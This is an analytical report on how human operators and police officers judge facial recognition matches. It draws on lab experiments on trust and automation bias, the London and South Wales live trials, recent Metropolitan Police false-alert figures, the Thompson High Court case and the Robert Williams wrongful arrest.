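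The poor system was right on only 54.8 per cent of pairs, but it did not make people noticeably less accurate, even when they had been told only that it would be right on "most" trials. Carragher and Hancock infer that people can partly gauge a system's accuracy as they use it. That seems likely, since someone who followed this system as readily as participants followed the accurate ones would have lost at least 7 percentage points of accuracy. However, people may still have followed some of the poor labels, because someone who was only guessing about a difficult pair would lose nothing, on average, by taking advice that was right slightly more than half the time.

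### Why a second look misses errors

People overrule some of the system's correct answers without reliably catching its wrong ones. In Experiment 1a, a wrong label lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points on different-person pairs and 10 points on same-person pairs, compared with the change in the control group. These figures are rough because they come from only four pairs of faces.

The usual explanation is that people and algorithms find the same pairs hard. Carragher and Hancock tested this by comparing the algorithm's scores with the unaided answers of 383 people. Higher scores went with higher human accuracy on same-person pairs (r = 0.56) and, more weakly, with lower accuracy on different-person pairs (r = −0.27). Squaring the correlations shows that the scores accounted for about 31 per cent of the variation in accuracy on same-person pairs and about 7 per cent on different-person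 pairs. More than 90 per cent of people were right about some pairs with scores near the threshold, and fewer than half were right about some pairs with scores far from it.

A false alert is always a different-person pair, so the weaker correlation is the relevant one. Alone, it is weak evidence that the software and the operator mistake the same strangers for one person. But the pairs in this test did not come from a search, which picks out the closest look-alikes. Even a weak correlation can matter among pairs that look so alike, and the volunteers tested by Edakoth and colleagues found false matches harder to spot when the pairs had passed a stricter threshold. It is therefore reasonable to expect false alerts to be harder to judge than the average pair of strangers, though not that every one will fool the operator.

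Shared difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because people also accept the system's errors on easy pairs. In Experiment 3, one group saw wrong labels only on pairs that at least 89 per cent of people had judged correctly without help. Carragher and Hancock predicted that this group would beat the system by correcting its obvious mistakes and following its other answers. Instead, the group scored 82.9 per cent, compared with 90.5 per cent for the system alone. Wrong labels made people less accurate even on these easy pairs, though they reduced accuracy more on the hard pairs, where participants were presumably less sure of their own answers.

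Hua and colleagues asked participants to answer before and after seeing the system's verdict. Participants were only slightly more willing to follow the system when it was right than when it was wrong. They switched roughly half the time when it correctly contradicted a wrong answer, going by the published totals, and between 31 and 45 per cent of the time when it wrongly contradicted a correct one, depending on how long they had seen the faces.

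Participants decided whether to switch to the system's answer mainly by how confident they were in their own. They switched on about 30 per cent of the pairs where they had first been guessing, but on only 7 per cent of those where they had answered "definitely". Their certainty was not a good guide, since 26 per cent of their first "definitely" answers were wrong. The system was right on 92.3 per cent of pairs, which gives odds of 12 to 1, compared with about 2.8 to 1 for a "definitely" answer. If the two disagreed and their errors were independent, the system was about four times as likely to be right.

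An operator's confidence in his own judgement helps to explain how he can follow a system both too much and too little. He may accept a false alert because he has no strong impression of his own, then reject a correct match on the next alert because he feels certain that the faces differ.

### More trust helps and harms

A reviewer who trusts the system should overrule fewer of its correct answers, but he may also accept more of its errors. Hua and colleagues describe a follow-up to the 2022 experiments. The follow-up tested 160 Americans, recruited online, who knew that the system was right on 95 per cent of pairs. Their average accuracy rose from 82 per cent alone to 91 per cent with the system's help, and those who trusted automation more, relative to their confidence in themselves, gained more.

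Before receiving any help, 130 participants said they trusted the system to assist them and 30 said they did not. Each person later saw two pairs for which the system gave the wrong answer. Those who trusted it judged an average of 1.06 of these pairs correctly, compared with 1.33 for those who did not. Without the wrong answers, both groups had averaged about 1.55 correct on two similar pairs. Participants who trusted the system still did at least as well overall, because it was right on far more pairs than it got wrong and they gained more on those pairs.

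Participants also seem to have expected to overrule the system. On average, they predicted that they would be right on 81.5 per cent of pairs with its help, though they had been told its accuracy and could have reached 95 per cent by copying every answer. Perhaps they doubted the stated figure, or thought the task required them to use their own judgement. An officer who believes he must do more than approve the system's matches could overrule correct alerts for the same reason.

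Some people used the system well. Almost half of the participants matched or beat its 95 per cent accuracy, and 15 of the 160 judged every pair correctly. Those who reached 95 per cent tended to be better at comparing faces in the first place. But the test was easier than the researchers had intended, and each person saw only 40 pairs with help, so a perfect score meant correcting the system's two errors and making none of their own. People's confidence in their ability was not significantly correlated with their accuracy.

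### Less time to look

Time pressure gives people a better reason to rely on the system, because they learn less from the faces. In Hua and colleagues' experiment, the system's help raised accuracy most when the faces appeared for only 2 seconds. Final accuracy was 77.6 per cent after 2 seconds, 79.3 per cent after 5 and 79.8 per cent after 10, so the help removed much of the disadvantage of a short look. An earlier version with an easier test showed the same pattern, but the effects were not statistically significant.

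Participants changed their answers on 17.7 per cent of pairs after a 2-second look and 14.8 per cent after a 10-second look. Their first answers were worse after the shorter look, so an accurate system contradicted them more often and they had more chances to switch. The higher rate therefore does not necessarily mean that time pressure made them more deferential.

Hua and colleagues also predicted that people would accept more of the system's errors under time pressure, but they found no significant increase. Participants did give up a larger share of their correct answers after seeing the faces for 2 or 5 seconds (44 and 45 per cent) than for 10 (31 per cent). Because the system made only two errors at each viewing time, the experiment can't rule out a real effect of that size. It also limited how long participants saw the faces but not how long they had to answer, whereas an operator may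 have to look and decide quickly before the person walks away.

### When nearly every alert is correct

The Metropolitan Police's own figures suggest that only about one alert in 200 is wrong, and people miss more mismatches when mismatches are rare. Each rejection is also more likely to be a mistake when mismatches are rare, even if the operator is just as good at comparing faces. Suppose a system raises 1,000 alerts, of which 995 are correct and 5 are false. An operator catches 4 of the 5 false alerts and wrongly rejects 10 per cent of the correct ones, which is better than the average participant did in any of Carragher and Hancock's experiments. About 100 of the roughly 104 alerts the operator rejects are correct.

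Judged by accuracy alone, this operator makes the system worse, because he raises the number of errors from 5 to about 101. But the two kinds of error affect different people. He saves 4 people from a mistaken stop and lets about 100 people on the watchlist walk past. His check is worth having only if one mistaken stop is at least as bad as losing about 25 correct matches. That might be a reasonable view if officers are likely to handcuff the person they stop, or if the people on the watchlist are wanted for minor offences. It is harder to defend if the people on the watchlist are dangerous or missing. It would be wrong to criticise an operator for "disuse" without deciding how these harms compare.

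### Professionals

The experiments so far in this section used members of the public. Ng compared 28 professionals with 28 novices of similar age and the same mix of sexes. The professionals were 17 facial examiners, three facial reviewers, two police investigators and six people in other roles. Everyone judged 40 pairs, first alone and then with a "same" or "different" label. Half the labels were wrong, and Ng told participants only that the system's reliability was unknown.

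With correct labels, the professionals' final answers were right 95 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent for the novices. With wrong labels, the figures fell to 72 and 68 per cent, and the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant. The professionals' advantage was therefore smallest on the pairs with wrong labels, where a police force would most need their skill. The results do not show how much of the gap arose because correct labels improved accuracy and how much because wrong labels reduced it. The study also included only two police investigators, too few to compare with the examiners.

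After seeing each label, participants rated their trust in it from 0 to 100. Professionals gave correct labels an average of 55 and wrong ones 35, while novices gave 72 and 52. Both groups could evidently tell, to some extent, which labels were wrong. But although professionals trusted the labels less, both groups changed a correct answer to a wrong one at similar rates, on about 15 per cent of same-person pairs and 9 per cent of different-person pairs.

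Most officers who act on an alert are not facial examiners. White, Kemp and colleagues (*Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, 2014) asked passport officers to compare photographs with people who were physically present, much as a street officer does after a stop. The officers accepted 14 per cent of the photographs that showed someone else. According to Carragher and Hancock, individual officers' accuracy in that study ranged from 57 to 95 per cent, so accuracy may depend more on the individual than on the job title.

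### Advice that officers already agree with

*'Just like I thought'* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) reports an experiment with 124 serving Dutch police officers, though it did not involve faces. The officers read about a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing, and for each chose between two places to intercept the offenders. A mock computer system recommended one of the two. The researchers had interviewed other officers to find out which place police would usually favour. For the cash machine robbery, it was the one near the motorway, because such robbers tend to escape in fast cars.

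Officers rated their trust in each recommendation from 1 to 7. Trust averaged about 5.3 when the system recommended the place that police would favour. When it recommended the other place, trust averaged 4.7 without an explanation and 5.0 with one. The difference between favoured and unfavoured places was statistically significant, but the effect of the explanations was not. Officers who trusted a recommendation more were also more likely to follow it. Selten and colleagues conclude that officers do not blindly follow such systems but are prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to accept information that supports what they already believe.

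The first part of that conclusion is better supported than the second. If an officer has good reason to expect robbers to take the motorway, a recommendation that agrees with him is more likely to be right, and he should trust it more. Evidence of bias would have to show that agreement raised trust by more than the officers' own accuracy justified. The researchers also did not record what each officer would have chosen without advice, so "agreement" means agreement with police opinion in general.

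The effect on behaviour may also have been small. Each extra point of trust was associated with about 1.28 times the odds of following the advice. In the main analysis, trust was about 0.38 of a point higher for favoured places, which would correspond to odds only about 10 per cent higher. Officers still rated their trust in the unfavoured recommendations above the midpoint of the scale.

A live operator usually has no opinion about a passer-by until the alert appears, so there is no earlier belief to confirm. The Dutch result is more relevant to an investigator who already suspects somebody before seeing a candidate list. He may trust the system because the list supports his suspicion, and doubt it if the suspect is missing.

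Explaining a recommendation may not correct misplaced trust. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) describes a test of written, visual and combined explanations in predictive policing, with retired police officers and members of the public. The combined explanations increased the retired officers' trust in the system but did not improve their decisions.

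## From alert to street stop in live facial recognition

Wrongly accepting a match has more serious consequences in a live deployment than in an experiment, because the operator sends police officers after the wrong person. The operator may also have only seconds to decide before the person walks away. Most of the detailed evidence on how officers handle live alerts comes from trials that South Wales Police and the Metropolitan Police ran between 2016 and 2019.

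### The check, the radio message and the approach

Fussey and Murray's *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (2019) says that operators in London were supposed to accept a match "on the balance of probability", meaning they had to think it more likely than not. They then radioed a description of the person to the street officers.

The descriptions that operators radioed to officers were often poor. The software compares faces, but officers searching a crowd depend mostly on clothes. On the coldest day of one winter, operators could tell officers little more than to look for a woman in a black coat with a fur hood. In Leicester Square, just before Christmas, the camera showed only a man's face, so officers had to look for somebody blond in his twenties. In Cardiff, operators couldn't see that a man was riding a bicycle, so nobody understood how he had got away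 so quickly.

By the last two London deployments, in Romford, street officers received alerts directly on phones. The phones also showed weaker matches, below the system threshold of 0.55, with the strongest at the top, so officers had something like a candidate list.

When street officers found the person, they had a script. They explained that the police were testing facial recognition and that the person had set off an alert, then asked for a name. Most people showed an identity document. If someone did not, officers could scan their fingerprints, and if the person refused, officers could arrest them and take them to a police station. An identity check is far more reliable than a second look at two photographs, but it happens after officers have stopped someone.

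The Metropolitan Police's current policy dates from September 2024. The High Court judgment in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026) quotes the policy's rules on alerts. Officers must consider whether something about the person, the system or the surroundings could have produced the alert, and they must not approach the person automatically. But if they accept the match and see no special risk, the "general expectation" is that they will approach.

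### What researchers saw in the vans

The 2021 article by Fussey and colleagues combines two separate studies. In South Wales, researchers spent 35 hours at seven deployments between June 2017 and March 2018, and analysed the system's output files and the operators' logs. In London, Fussey spent more than 50 hours at the last six of ten deployments, between June 2018 and February 2019, and attended briefings and planning meetings. London had so few alerts that the researchers could log each one by hand and check the record with the force's evaluators. Both teams interviewed officers and talked with them during the long waits. South Wales Police funded the Welsh study, and a public research council funded the London one. The teams compared notes only after collecting most of their data, which makes their shared observations somewhat more credible.

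The totals below are sums of the figures for individual events.

| Deployments | Alerts | Judged credible | Identity checked | Confirmed correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Wales, Champions League final | 2,632 | 78 (3%) | not given | not given |
| South Wales, all other events | 268 | 80 (30%) | not given | not given |
| London, six deployments | 42 | 26 (62%) | 22 | 8 |

For London, the table in the 2021 article adds up to 43 alerts, of which officers judged 27 credible and 9 proved correct, while the text gives 26 credible alerts out of 42. The difference comes from counting one man twice. According to the log that Fussey and Murray published, he walked past the Romford cameras twice on 31 January 2019 and set off a second alert after officers had already checked him. Counting him once gives 42 alerts, 26 judged credible and 8 correct.

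Officers in South Wales accepted 158 of 2,900 alerts, about 5 per cent, while officers in London accepted most of theirs. The alerts were too different for this gap to show that London officers were more deferential. For the Champions League final, South Wales Police had collected watchlist photographs from several countries, some of them surveillance pictures of people squinting or tilting their heads. The software produced hundreds of false alerts a day, and operators could presumably reject many of them at a glance. The gap is smaller without the final, but the cameras, watchlists and software still varied between the two forces and over time.

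Fussey and Murray call human judgement of the London alerts "extremely unreliable", because only 8 of the 26 that officers accepted proved correct. That seems a little harsh. Four of the 26 people got away, usually into a crowd, so nobody knows whether those alerts were correct. The result also depends on how many alerts were correct before officers checked them. If all 16 alerts that officers rejected were false, then 8 of the 38 alerts with a known or assumed outcome were correct (21 per cent), and the officers' check raised this to 8 of 22 (36 per cent). On that assumption the check helped, but officers still accepted 14 of the 30 false alerts. In Howard and colleagues' experiment, volunteers accepted 25 per cent of different-person pairs labelled "same", though those pairs did not come from a search for look-alikes.

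The journalist Tony Thompson (2019) wrote in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* that the system was 81 per cent inaccurate. That figure counts 34 alerts as errors, although officers never checked the identities behind 20 of them. The Metropolitan Police declined to use its right of reply when it saw a draft of the study, but attacked the findings after publication.

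### Scores read aloud

During training, South Wales Police told operators to ignore the similarity scores and concentrate on the faces. Fussey and colleagues report that the scores still seemed to influence operators regularly. Operators often read them aloud and remarked on high ones. On several occasions in London, a high score tipped the decision towards stopping someone.

This is the most direct evidence from the field that match scores affect police suspicion, but it relies on the observers' interpretation. They heard an officer read out a score and saw what he did next, but they couldn't know what he would have done without it. Pairs with high scores tend to look more alike, so an officer may mention the score when the faces have already persuaded him. The officers also knew that a researcher was watching, which may have made them more careful.

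At the Soho and Romford deployments in London, for which Fussey and Murray list the scores, officers tried to stop 7 of the 9 people with scores of 0.60 or more, and 14 of the 28 with lower scores. We would expect this pattern whether the scores swayed the officers or the officers never looked at them and simply judged the faces. To measure the scores' effect, a force would have to hide the score for a random half of its alerts and compare the decisions, which neither trial did.

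Officers also had good reason to take a high score seriously. At Soho and Romford, they checked the identities of 17 people after alerts. The match was correct for 6 of the 7 people with scores of 0.60 or more, but for only 2 of the 10 with lower scores. The sample is small, but an operator who followed the Welsh instruction would probably have ignored useful evidence. A threshold of 0.60 would have reduced the alerts at these deployments from 37 to 9, but would also have missed 2 of the 8 people correctly identified. According to the evidence before Holgate and Farbey, the Metropolitan Police used a threshold of 0.6 from January 2020.

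Some officers in the van also considered the watchlisted person's alleged offence when deciding whether the faces matched. As with the scores, the observers could not tell how often this changed a decision.

### The presumption to intervene

Fussey and Murray cite several police habits in London as evidence of a "presumption to intervene", meaning that officers tended to approach a person the system had flagged unless they had a clear reason not to.

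Operators sometimes radioed a description while they were still comparing the faces. This gave the street officers a head start, but they tried to stop the person every time, even when the operators eventually decided that the match was not credible.

When operators in London disagreed, they always decided in favour of a stop. By the second Romford deployment, this had become a policy. In one case, officers set off after a woman whose match scored 0.56 while the operators still disagreed, lost her in the crowd, and later agreed that she was not the person on the watchlist. In South Wales, disagreements did not always end in a decision to stop someone.

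The phones added to this tendency. Police had intended them partly as a second check, so that a street officer could reject a match after seeing the person up close. But street officers never rejected a match that the operators had accepted, and they often acted on matches that the operators had rejected or were still considering. At the second Romford deployment, street officers made the decisive choice to stop someone at least five times. Two of those people were wanted, and the other three had been misidentified.

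One of the three was a 14-year-old boy in school uniform, whose alert had a score of 0.56. Five plain-clothes officers surrounded him and led him by the wrists into a side street. A researcher watching nearby describes him as visibly distressed. The operators judged the match not credible only after the officers had stopped him.

Haste made mistakes more likely. In Leicester Square on 17 December 2018, an alert with a score of 0.57 came up when the van's radio and tablets were not working. The operator decided almost at once and ran after the man, who had already crossed most of the square. He was not the wanted man. When officers compared the pictures again with more time, they saw that the man on the watchlist had moles, the passer-by had none, and their eyes were different colours.

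Where the street officers stood affected how long operators had to think. At the Stratford shopping centre, officers waited directly below the cameras or a few metres behind them, so a person walked past them within seconds of setting off an alert. Standing further away would have given the operators more time but made the officers more likely to lose the person. Experiments on time pressure suggest that people's own judgement gets worse when they see faces only briefly, which makes the system's result matter more.

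Long periods without alerts may also have encouraged officers to act when one came. At the second Stratford deployment, the only alert in 10 hours matched a woman to a watchlist entry for serious firearms offences. The control room staff had been bored and were suddenly busy. Officers lost the woman among the shoppers, found her again with the centre's security cameras, and learned that she was not the person on the watchlist. Fussey and colleagues suggest that bored officers may give the algorithm more weight because an alert offers relief. This is reasonable, but one alert isn't enough to test it. Operators at the Champions League final were also bored, in their case by a stream of false alerts, and they rejected nearly all of them.

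Seeing errors made some officers more sceptical. One South Wales operator trusted the alerts less after a day without a correct one, although colleagues elsewhere in the city had made several arrests. In London, officers accepted all five alerts at Stratford, all of them wrong, but only 21 of 37 later alerts at Soho and Romford. They may have learnt from their mistakes, but the later alerts may also have been easier to reject. At early briefings, senior officers had told them that an alert was never enough to establish identity, and also that the system was "100% effective" at spotting people on the watchlist.

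The presumption to intervene may be a form of automation bias, as Computer Weekly describes it, but an officer can also approach someone without believing the match. He may think that a mistaken stop takes a minute of an innocent person's time, while a missed match lets a dangerous man go. In London, officers stopped 14 wrong people and 8 right ones. On those figures, the policy was worthwhile if missing a wanted person was at least 1.75 times as bad as stopping the wrong one. Whether it was that much worse depends on what the wanted person had done and on how officers treated the people they stopped, since a polite question is easier to defend than what happened to the boy in Romford.

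If officers had always waited for the control room operators and followed their more cautious view, they would probably also have missed 2 of their 8 correct matches. In Soho, an officer left the van to stop a man with a score of 0.63 while his colleagues were starting to conclude that the two faces differed too much in age. The man was wanted. In Romford, street officers stopped another wanted man whose match the operators had rejected.

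### Who can be suspected

Someone chooses the watchlist before the cameras are switched on, so officers can only receive an alert about a person who is on it or looks like someone who is. Fussey and colleagues contrast this "bureaucratic" suspicion with what David Matza called "incidental" suspicion, in which a detective starts with a crime and looks for a person the evidence connects to it.

Police therefore use much of their discretion when they compile the watchlist. In the trials, watchlists ranged from a handful of people for a royal visit to 2,401 for a day in Romford. As a precaution, South Wales Police once included people whom intelligence units suspected of picking pockets at concerts. In Soho, officers tried to add local "characters" known for antisocial behaviour. Some London officers favoured a list of everyone wanted in the city, which would have held more than 23,700 people.

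The strength of the suspicion depends on why the person is listed. If a court has issued an arrest warrant, a judge or magistrate has already considered the case, so "bureaucratic" makes the suspicion sound more arbitrary than it is. The term fits the suspected pickpockets better. Some people on watchlists are not suspects, since the Metropolitan Police's 2024 policy allows officers to look for missing people and, in some circumstances, victims of serious crime. An alert looks similar in all these cases, but the officer's reasons for approaching are very different.

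Outdated records can also make an officer suspect someone without good reason. The man who set off two alerts at Romford was the person on the watchlist, but the courts had already dealt with his case and the police no longer wanted him. In Soho, a correctly matched man said the courts had already dealt with the offence on the list, but officers found that he was also wanted for malicious communications, a lesser offence, and arrested him. Even a false match could end in an arrest. The first person stopped in Soho was not the man on the watchlist, but his fingerprints showed that police wanted him for something else.

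These cases complicate the idea of a "correct" alert. The software can match a face correctly even when the police are mistaken about why the person is wanted. A mistaken stop can also lead to an arrest that makes the deployment look successful. Neither outcome shows whether the officer judged the two faces well.

The watchlist also reproduces any bias in who ends up in police records. Fussey and colleagues note that police attention falls disproportionately on young people and on African Caribbean and other ethnic minorities, so their photographs are more likely to be available. Even an operator who compares faces without prejudice could therefore send officers mostly after people from these groups.

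Some people attracted suspicion without setting off an alert, because police at Romford treated attempts to avoid the cameras as suspicious. Fussey and Murray report that the first Romford deployment ended early because so many officers were busy with arrests of people who had refused to walk past the cameras. They point out that in a research trial, avoiding the cameras would count as declining to take part.

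### What an alert does to the encounter

On 23 February 2024, officers near London Bridge station stopped Shaun Thompson, a 39-year-old black man who volunteers with a group that tries to keep young people out of crime. The system had matched him to a watchlist photograph of his brother. A court had issued a warrant for the brother's arrest for breach of bail, after an allegation that he had caused Thompson grievous bodily harm.

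According to Holgate and Farbey, the officers doubted that Thompson was the man on the watchlist, but they questioned him anyway and made him prove his identity. When he refused to let them take his fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him. They ended the stop after looking up his brother on the Police National Computer and seeing a copy of Thompson's passport photograph on his phone. Computer Weekly reports that the officers held him for almost 30 minutes, although it wrongly dates the stop to February 2025.

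The mistake is easy to understand, since brothers often look alike and an officer who knew one of them might have confused them too. In the label experiments, people accepted a weaker likeness because a computer had labelled the faces "same". Thompson's officers doubted the likeness, yet they still expected him to show that he was not the wanted man. The alert seems to have affected how they treated him more than how they judged the likeness. One case can't show how large that effect was, because we don't know how the same officers would have treated him if a colleague had pointed him out by mistake.

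There is experimental evidence, though not from facial recognition, that information officers receive before an encounter can change what they do in it. In Taylor's (2020) *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force*, 306 serving officers faced a scene in a firearms simulator. They came from 18 agencies, according to Inlander's *Study*. Taylor randomly divided them into three groups, which heard different versions of a call about a possible trespass. The officers then used laser guns to respond to a video on a large screen, according to Forensic's *Incorrect Dispatch Information Linked to Deadly Force*.

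The person in the video was ambiguously armed, so officers had to decide quickly whether he was a threat. Taylor found that they relied heavily on what the dispatcher had told them when deciding whether to shoot. Those given wrong information were significantly more likely to shoot by mistake. Officers were randomly assigned to hear different calls, so the calls must have caused the difference. Nobody can draw the same causal conclusion about the scores in the London vans.

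The officers in Taylor's experiment had to decide whether someone was dangerous, whereas an officer responding to an alert first has to decide who someone is. Most British officers also don't carry guns. The experiment is therefore poor evidence about whether an alert makes two faces look alike. It is more relevant to how officers respond to the information that comes with the alert. When the system matched the woman in Stratford to an entry for firearms offences, officers had reason to approach her as if she might be armed. After a false alert, officers may treat a stranger as someone else's record suggests until they have checked the stranger's identity. Officers still have good reason to want the warning, because it can protect them when the match is correct.

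### False alerts since the trials

Holgate and Farbey's judgment gives newer figures from London than the fieldwork. The Metropolitan Police raised the threshold from 0.6 to 0.62 on 11 July 2024 and to 0.64 two weeks later. POST gives 0.6 for the whole of 2024–25, but the dates in the judgment are more specific.

| Period | System threshold | False alerts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January to 10 September 2024 | 0.6, rising to 0.64 | 2.1% of alerts, or 1 for every 33,435 faces |
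| 11 September to 31 December 2024 | 0.64 | None in 453 alerts |
| 1 January to 10 October 2025 | 0.64 | 12, of which 4 led to no contact with the person |

At the earlier rate of 2.1 per cent, about 9 or 10 of the 453 alerts in late 2024 would have been false, so the fall is very unlikely to be due to chance. The higher threshold is the obvious explanation. It may also account for part of the gap between the Metropolitan Police's results and Mansfield's test, which used a threshold of 0.6.

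The last row is the best recent evidence about the human check. In 8 of the 12 cases, officers had some contact with the wrongly matched person. The check therefore prevented contact in at most a third of the cases, since some of the other four people may have walked away before officers reached them. With only 12 cases, the true proportion could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 65 per cent. A false match that passes a higher threshold is likely to be a closer look-alike, so officers may now have a harder task than they did during the trials.

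Eight mistaken approaches in nine months is a small number for a system that scanned more than 3 million faces in a year. The figures don't include how often officers rejected a correct alert, because police normally don't check a person's identity after an operator rejects the match. The figures also don't include how long the eight encounters lasted or whether any resembled Thompson's.

### Whether an alert is enough for reasonable suspicion

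Police in England and Wales may stop and question people in the street, but they generally need reasonable suspicion to detain or search someone suspected of a crime. In a September 2025 paper quoted by Computer Weekly, Karen Yeung and Wenlong Li argued that an alert alone does not provide reasonable suspicion, because the match may be wrong. Officers should therefore approach the person on the understanding that an alert alone does not create a legal duty to cooperate.

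The Metropolitan Police's policy is similar. An alert should not count as sufficient grounds "by itself for arrest, search or detention", and officers should make further enquiries before using those powers.

The strongest reason to doubt this view is that, by the force's own count, only about one alert in 200 is wrong. Fussey and colleagues note that, under the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, an officer's recognition of someone may be grounds for a stop and search. Officers who think they remember a face from a briefing are surely wrong more often than the system. If their memory can justify a search, it is not obvious why a more reliable match can't.

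A correct match establishes only that the passer-by is the person on the list, not that he has committed an offence. The list may include missing people or people whose cases the courts have already dealt with. An average success rate is also a poor guide to a particular alert when the wanted man has a brother who looks like him. The officer can usually learn more in a few seconds by looking at the person and asking his name, so an alert may be a very good reason to talk to him but a poor reason to act without doing so.

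In practice, people may find it hard to use their freedom not to cooperate. The policy allows an officer to arrest or detain a "non-compliant" person before making further checks if the officer honestly believes this is necessary, provided the officer makes the checks as soon as reasonably possible. Someone who knows they are not the wanted person may see no reason to answer questions, but an officer who has just received an alert may take the refusal as a sign that they are. The alert can thus increase suspicion indirectly, by changing how the officer interprets an ordinary reaction.

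Thompson's claim initially covered the use of the cameras on the day he was stopped, but he withdrew that part in return for a payment and terms on legal costs, so no court ruled on whether the officers had acted lawfully. He and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, then challenged the new policy, arguing that it gave officers too much freedom to choose where, why and against whom to use the cameras.

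The court dismissed the claim on 21 April 2026. According to the High Court of Justice's *Press Summary* (2026), the judges found that the policy's rules on watchlists, locations and authorisation were clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions. The claimants had not argued that the policy was disproportionate. The judges quoted the policy's passages on alerts and arrests, but the case did not require them to decide when an alert amounts to reasonable suspicion. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, notes that significant questions remain unanswered because the challenge was framed narrowly.

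*MPS wins judicial review over use of LFR* (Police Professional, 2026) quotes Metropolitan Police Commissioner Sir Mark Rowley welcoming the judgment as significant. *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* (Starkey, 2026) reported on the day of the ruling that an appeal would follow.

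## From candidate to suspect in a criminal investigation

Officers responding to a live alert can settle most doubts within minutes by asking the person who he is. But a suspect found through a retrospective search may not hear about it for months, and by then several people may have compared his photograph with the probe image and agreed that he is the culprit.

In American cases, the path from a search to an arrest often has four steps. An analyst picks one face from the candidate list. An investigator receives that person's name and photograph. The investigator puts the photograph in a line-up with five fillers and shows the line-up to a witness. If the witness picks that photograph, the investigator cites the choice in applying for an arrest warrant. The investigator may also know the suspect's criminal record, and such information affected whom participants chose in *Cognitive Bias Affects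 Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*.

The line-up often makes the arrest possible. American police need probable cause to arrest someone, which means enough evidence for a reasonable belief that the person committed a crime. The *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024), which the campaign group filed in a lawsuit against a Detroit detective, says that both the detective and the city accept that a facial recognition match can't provide probable cause. Under American case law, a reliable identification by a witness can provide it.

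### What a witness's choice adds

Suppose a witness picks the culprit 60 per cent of the time when he is in the line-up. She picks an ordinary innocent suspect, whom police found through a tip or a number plate, 6 per cent of the time, as would happen in a fair line-up of six if 36 per cent of witnesses picked someone. But she picks an innocent look-alike 40 per cent of the time, because he resembles the culprit more than the fillers do. Suppose also that, before the line-up, the suspect is as likely to be guilty as innocent.

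Bayes' rule gives the odds after she picks the suspect:

odds of guilt after = odds before × (chance of picking the culprit / chance of picking this innocent suspect)

For the ordinary suspect, the fraction is 60/6, so the witness's choice multiplies the odds by 10 and the chance that he is guilty rises to 91 per cent. For the look-alike, the fraction is 60/40, so the odds rise only 1.5 times and the chance of guilt is 60 per cent. The witness's memory is equally good in both cases, but the software selected the look-alike because he resembled the culprit, so she might well have picked him even if he were innocent.

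An investigator who overlooks this counts the same likeness twice. A second witness can make the mistake worse. If two witnesses independently pick the look-alike, the chance that he is guilty is about 69 per cent, but an investigator who multiplied the odds by 10 each time would put it at 99 per cent. Kovera (2023), in *Report on Eyewitness Identification Issues*, notes that several witnesses picked the same innocent person in 32 per cent of the American DNA exonerations that involved a mistaken identification.

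Even odds may also be too high a starting point for a suspect linked to the crime only by a search. The table repeats the calculation for lower starting odds.

| Chance of guilt before the line-up | After the witness picks an ordinary suspect | After the witness picks a look-alike |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91% | 60% |
| 20% | 71% | 27% |
| 10% | 53% | 14% |
| 4% | 29% | 6% |

The last row corresponds to an estimate by James Craig, a former Detroit police chief, who said the technology would misidentify people 96 per cent of the time if police used it alone. He made the estimate in a remark and did not measure it, and the true proportion must vary a great deal with the image and the gallery.

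The 40 per cent in the example is invented, but there is evidence for the effect. Kovera cites a meta-analysis by Fitzgerald and colleagues, which found that witnesses pick innocent suspects more often when the fillers look less like the culprit. The ACLU argues that fillers chosen by hand "necessarily" look less like the culprit than a face chosen by an algorithm. That is too strong, because people and software judge likeness differently, and a filler might look more like the culprit than the candidate does. But an analyst has usually picked the candidate by eye as well, so a witness would probably also think he looks like the culprit.

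A witness who was at the scene may remember things the camera did not record, such as the culprit's height or voice, which would make her evidence more independent of the search. But a photo line-up usually shows only faces, so she has little chance to use those memories.

### How Detroit police came to arrest Robert Williams

The most detailed record of this process comes from Robert Williams's lawsuit against the city of Detroit. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023) gives his side. The city settled for $300,000, according to MIRS's *Detroit Police Settle Facial Recognition Lawsuit*, so no court ruled on his allegations. Jennifer Coulson, the Michigan State Police examiner who selected his photograph, described the search under oath in *Videotaped deposition of Jennifer Coulson* (2023).

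On 2 October 2018, a man stole five watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. Security cameras filmed him from above and at a distance, and a baseball cap shaded his face. A salesperson had spoken to him face to face in good light for about 25 seconds. Detroit police had the case within days but, according to the complaint, did nothing for five months. On 8 March 2019, a detective requested a facial recognition search.

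Coulson received three stills, chose one and cropped out the other people. She searched a Michigan database of driving licence photographs and mugshots with two algorithms, made by Rank One and NEC, each of which returned either 243 faces or none. Williams was ninth on Rank One's list but did not appear on NEC's. A third search, of an FBI database, returned no faces. Coulson noticed that Williams was missing from the NEC list, but no protocol required her to act on this, and she told a lawyer that she had done nothing with the information.

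Rank One's algorithm returned a photograph from an expired licence. Williams had a newer licence photograph on file, but according to the complaint it did not come up as a likely match. If both photographs were in the database, as Coulson's description of it suggests, the two algorithms could have returned his face four times in total but did so only once. This was evidence against the match, though probably not strong, since either algorithm could have missed the right man with such a poor image.

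A similarity score appeared directly below each face. Coulson said she does not look at the scores, although she knew the faces were in order of similarity. She can't be sure that the numbers had no influence on her, but she passed over eight faces that the software had rated higher, so she was not simply following it. She explained her choice by listing features she "liked" or "loved", including the tips of the man's ears, his nostrils, the thickness of his lips and the pattern of his facial hair. The lawyer had asked her only about similarities, so her answer doesn't show that she overlooked differences. Her records wouldn't show this either, because she wrote up only the comparisons that produced a lead.

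A second reviewer then checked the match and agreed with it, but Coulson had sent her only the report on Williams, without the candidate lists. She could compare the two faces but couldn't see how many other people resembled the thief. She also knew which face her colleague had chosen, and in Howard and colleagues' experiment, a human verdict influenced people about as much as a computer's.

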